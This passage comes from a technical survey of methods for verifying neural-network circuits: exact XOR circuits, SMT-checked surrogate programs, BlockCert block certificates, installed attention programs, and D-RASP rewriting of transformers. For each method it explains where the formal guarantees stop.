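A bound on one score doesn't guarantee equal decisions either, because the score of a wrong answer could still rise. Hadad and colleagues therefore repeated the digit experiment with a bound of 4 on the difference in every score. The margin lemma guarantees the same decision wherever the network's margin is above 8. Circuits that met this bound had 28.1 neurons on average, so most of the network again had to stay in the circuit.

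They also examined the choice to fix the removed parts at 0, by keeping the circuit's input fixed while letting the removed parts take any values that inputs in a region would give them. Only 38% to 58% of the circuits found by fixing these parts at 0 stayed within the tolerance, depending on the network. Finding a circuit that provably stays within it took up to an hour and a half.

A small example from the same paper shows that a network can contain several exact circuits. The network takes the exclusive-or of six parts, which compute

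x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ xor x₂, x₁ xor x₂, and 0.

The repeated parts cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first part alone is an exact circuit. The second and fourth parts together are another, because x₁ xor (x₁ xor x₂) is also x₂. The two circuits share no parts and suggest different programs, `return x2` and `return x1 ^ (x1 ^ x2)`. Both programs match the network on every input. So even with a proof for every link, the program may describe only one of several ways the network could produce its answer.

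Adding a part to an exact circuit can also make it inexact. The first part is exact on its own, but adding the second makes the circuit compute x₂ xor x₁ instead. The same happens in the network F if the goal is exclusive-or, since its first two units compute it but all three together do not.

### Surrogates and what they save

Somani first described his surrogate method in an online post, *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026). The method starts with a small circuit already extracted from a transformer. It trains a tiny ReLU network to match the circuit on every input in a limited domain, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens over a small vocabulary. It then searches a set of templates, such as counters, toggles and small state machines, for a Python program that does the same. Finally, an SMT solver compares the program with the ReLU network.

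For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agree on every input in the domain. For quotations, the program agreed with all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The circuit and the surrogate close this sequence with a single quotation mark, whereas the program closes it with a double one, which looks like the right answer for the task.

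The solver clearly found something that the dataset had missed, but it is less clear that the surrogate was needed. To know that a surrogate matches the circuit on every input, one has to run the circuit on every input or prove the match some other way. Running the circuit on every input gives a complete table of its outputs, which one could compare with the program directly. With four symbols, the table would have about a million rows for sequences of length ten. A surrogate saves work only if proving that it matches the circuit takes less computation than enumeration. If the match is checked only on a sample, the conclusion about the circuit is empirical.

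The method takes the circuit as given, so it proves nothing about how the circuit relates to the full transformer. A proof relating the two would have to cover the same sequences.

### Certificates from recorded prompts

*BlockCert*, by Sandro Andric, uses surrogates for much larger pieces. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and BlockCert replaces each block with an explicit Python implementation. It has been used on models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The method allows simplified surrogates, but in the experiments each one copies the original block's architecture and weights, so the remaining errors are numerical differences between two implementations of the same block. The Python code makes the calculation easier to inspect, but it doesn't explain what the weights do.

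Each surrogate comes with a certificate that lists its errors on recorded prompts and contains digital fingerprints of the files. Anyone can rerun the calculation and check that the files and the errors match the certificate. A match is good evidence that the reported experiment is accurate, but Andric acknowledges that it doesn't prove anything about other prompts.

The recorded prompts are few. For TinyLlama, a model with 22 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters, the standard set has four prompts totaling 90 tokens, and a harder set has ten prompts totaling 251. A block can also receive a certificate without matching on every recorded token, because the main threshold requires an error of at most 0.01 on only 94% of them.

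Andric does prove a general theorem, which he checked in Lean. Suppose that block i and its surrogate differ by at most εᵢ on every input, and that neither can magnify a change in its input by more than a factor Lᵢ. Then the outputs of the two complete stacks differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last.

The errors compound here as in the layer-by-layer bound for crosscoders. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that each error bound εᵢ holds for all inputs, and the certificates only measure the error on recorded inputs.

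Its bound would be useless for TinyLlama even if the measured errors held everywhere. Andric calculates magnification factors for five of the blocks, and they range from about 160,000 to 600,000. Part of this calculation is itself valid only in a limited region. If all 22 blocks had the smallest of these factors, the first block's error of 0.002 would contribute

0.002 × 160,000²¹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰⁶

to the bound. The largest error he measured in a model with replaced blocks was about 2.13.

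The theorem isn't needed for the recorded prompts, because one can run both models on them and measure the difference. Replacing every block changed TinyLlama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.00006 from about 253.16. The theorem would be useful for other prompts, but its premises have not been proved for them.

### Installing the program in the model

In verified distillation, Somani makes a program part of the model. The quote circuit from round C relied on two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. He replaced the learned rule that determines where each head attends with a short program that uses only token identities and positions. The heads kept learned matrices for reading and writing information.

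The model then needed further training to answer every prompt correctly. It eventually answered them all correctly when Somani allowed all its weights to change, but removing both programs from the trained model changed none of its choices.

He then froze everything except the matrices inside the two program heads. Removing those heads removes everything the training changed, so the rest of the model is the same before and after training. This proves that the training can't have created a new way around the programs, although it also couldn't remove an existing one.

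After this training, head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary for the circuit. The final circuit has three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, then to the program in head 7.11, and then to the scores. The domain is all 1,280 prompts from round C, half of which need a single quotation mark and half a double one.

| Link | Prompts covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
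| original model to modified model | none | no equivalence claim |
| modified model to circuit | all 1,280 | Somani ran both, and both were always right |
| circuit to reference program | all 1,280 | proof in exact arithmetic |

The last two links cover the same prompts, and running both functions on every prompt proves the middle link for that computer set-up. Together, these two links show that the modified model makes the same choice as the program between the two quotation marks on all 1,280 prompts.

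The proof doesn't apply to the original model. That model already had unusual attention and no normalisation before Somani replaced the rule inside two heads and retrained their matrices. The model's perplexity rose from 24.67 to 25.57. Somani says explicitly that he isn't claiming the original attention heads carried out the programs he installed. But the modified model is a working language model, and if someone deployed it in place of the original, the proof would apply to the system in use.

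Before installing the programs, Somani switched off both heads in the model without normalisation. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98.1%. When he switched off the whole selected circuit, it was right on 710, not far above the 640 it would get by always choosing the same mark. So the model depended heavily on some other part of the circuit, but it had a second route that rarely needed these two heads.

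A network that adds the outputs of two copies of the exclusive-or network behaves similarly. It outputs 0, 2, 2 and 0 on the four inputs, or 0, 1, 1 and 0 if either copy is removed, so its decisions stay the same. Each copy is an exact circuit for exclusive-or, and either one is enough to produce the same decisions.

The backup route is still in the modified model. With both program heads switched off, that model again gets 1,256 prompts right. Deleting the verified head would therefore leave its ability to close quotations almost intact. The proof shows that every edge is necessary in the circuit on its own, where deleting an edge causes errors on 640 prompts, but it doesn't show that the edge is necessary in the full model.

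The other parts of the model might also override the circuit on a prompt outside the domain. Somani has no proof for such prompts, and he reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short artificial input outside the domain.

Somani agrees that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts and comparing its choices with the program's would settle whether the two are equivalent. He argues that his framework also shows which edges are necessary, proves that irrelevant changes don't matter, covers continuous shifts of the internal vector, and leaves a record that others can check in exact arithmetic.

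The reply is only partly convincing. Testing the edges is also a finite job, since it means running three versions of the circuit, each with one edge deleted. Testing irrelevant changes is finite too, because both versions of each prompt are in the list. Only the continuous shifts can't be enumerated, and a short formula gives the permitted shift for each prompt, so no search is necessary. The whole verification took 67 seconds, and the solver's share was too small to measure. Exact arithmetic and a checkable record are advantages, but they don't extend the claim to new prompts.

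The result about shifts could help show that the model and the circuit agree on a larger domain. The model's last internal vector equals the circuit's vector plus a difference from the parts the circuit omits. If no coordinate of this difference exceeded the permitted shift, the model and the circuit would make the same choice. On the 1,280 prompts, the permitted shifts range from 0.015 to 0.036. The omitted parts of a language model probably contribute much more than that, so this approach would need either a larger circuit or a model whose omitted parts contribute less.

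### Rewriting a whole transformer

Huang and colleagues start with the entire transformer instead of a circuit. They rewrite it as a program in D-RASP, their version of the RASP language, and then shorten the program. The rewriting is exact under one assumption, but the shortening is inexact.

A transformer adds information about a token and its position into a single vector. The rewriting keeps them in separate variables. An attention score multiplies a vector from one position with a vector from another, so with two variables on each side it splits into four terms:

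(token + position) × (token + position) = token–token + token–position + position–token + position–position.

Each term gets its own table, calculated from the weights. The outputs of the first layer become new variables, the next layer splits in the same way, and so on. The feed-forward layers remain as functions inside the program.

This works exactly only if the model's normalisation steps are linear, but real ones divide by a quantity that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues prove that the transformer and the long program compute the same function if a fixed factor can replace this division without changing anything. For trained models, they choose the factors that change the output least, so the assumption is normally only approximately true.

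| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| replace each normalisation step with a linear one | approximate |
| rewrite the resulting transformer as a D-RASP program | exact, by a theorem |
| delete lines that have little effect | approximate |
| replace learned functions and tables with simple ones | approximate |

The long program can be enormous, because every route through the layers needs its own variables. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model gave a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model gave one of 16,201,616 lines. Deleting lines reduced both to the same three-line program, which counts how often each character occurs and gives the most common one the highest score.

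Huang and colleagues accept a short program if it matches the original model on at least 90% of random inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position on which the model was trained. Because the program is compared with the original model, errors from all the approximate steps count. An accepted program may still differ from the model on one input in ten, and the match rate is estimated from a sample.

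The method often succeeds by this standard. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, some models generalised to inputs longer than those they were trained on, and the method found short programs for these models. It also found programs for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which models generalised in this way. It failed on the models that did not generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that models which do generalise often contain simple algorithms.

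The theorem about the long program doesn't prove that the short one is equivalent to the network, but the short program is a good candidate for a proof. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a proof would have to bound the combined effect of the deleted lines and the other approximations on the scores. Suppose a character's score in the short program is w times its share of the string. If the two most common characters differ by one occurrence in a string of 150 characters, the margin is w/150. By the margin lemma, the total error in each score would have to stay below w/300 to guarantee the same answer. The bound therefore has to be tightest for the longest strings, and strings where the top characters tie would have to be left out of the domain.
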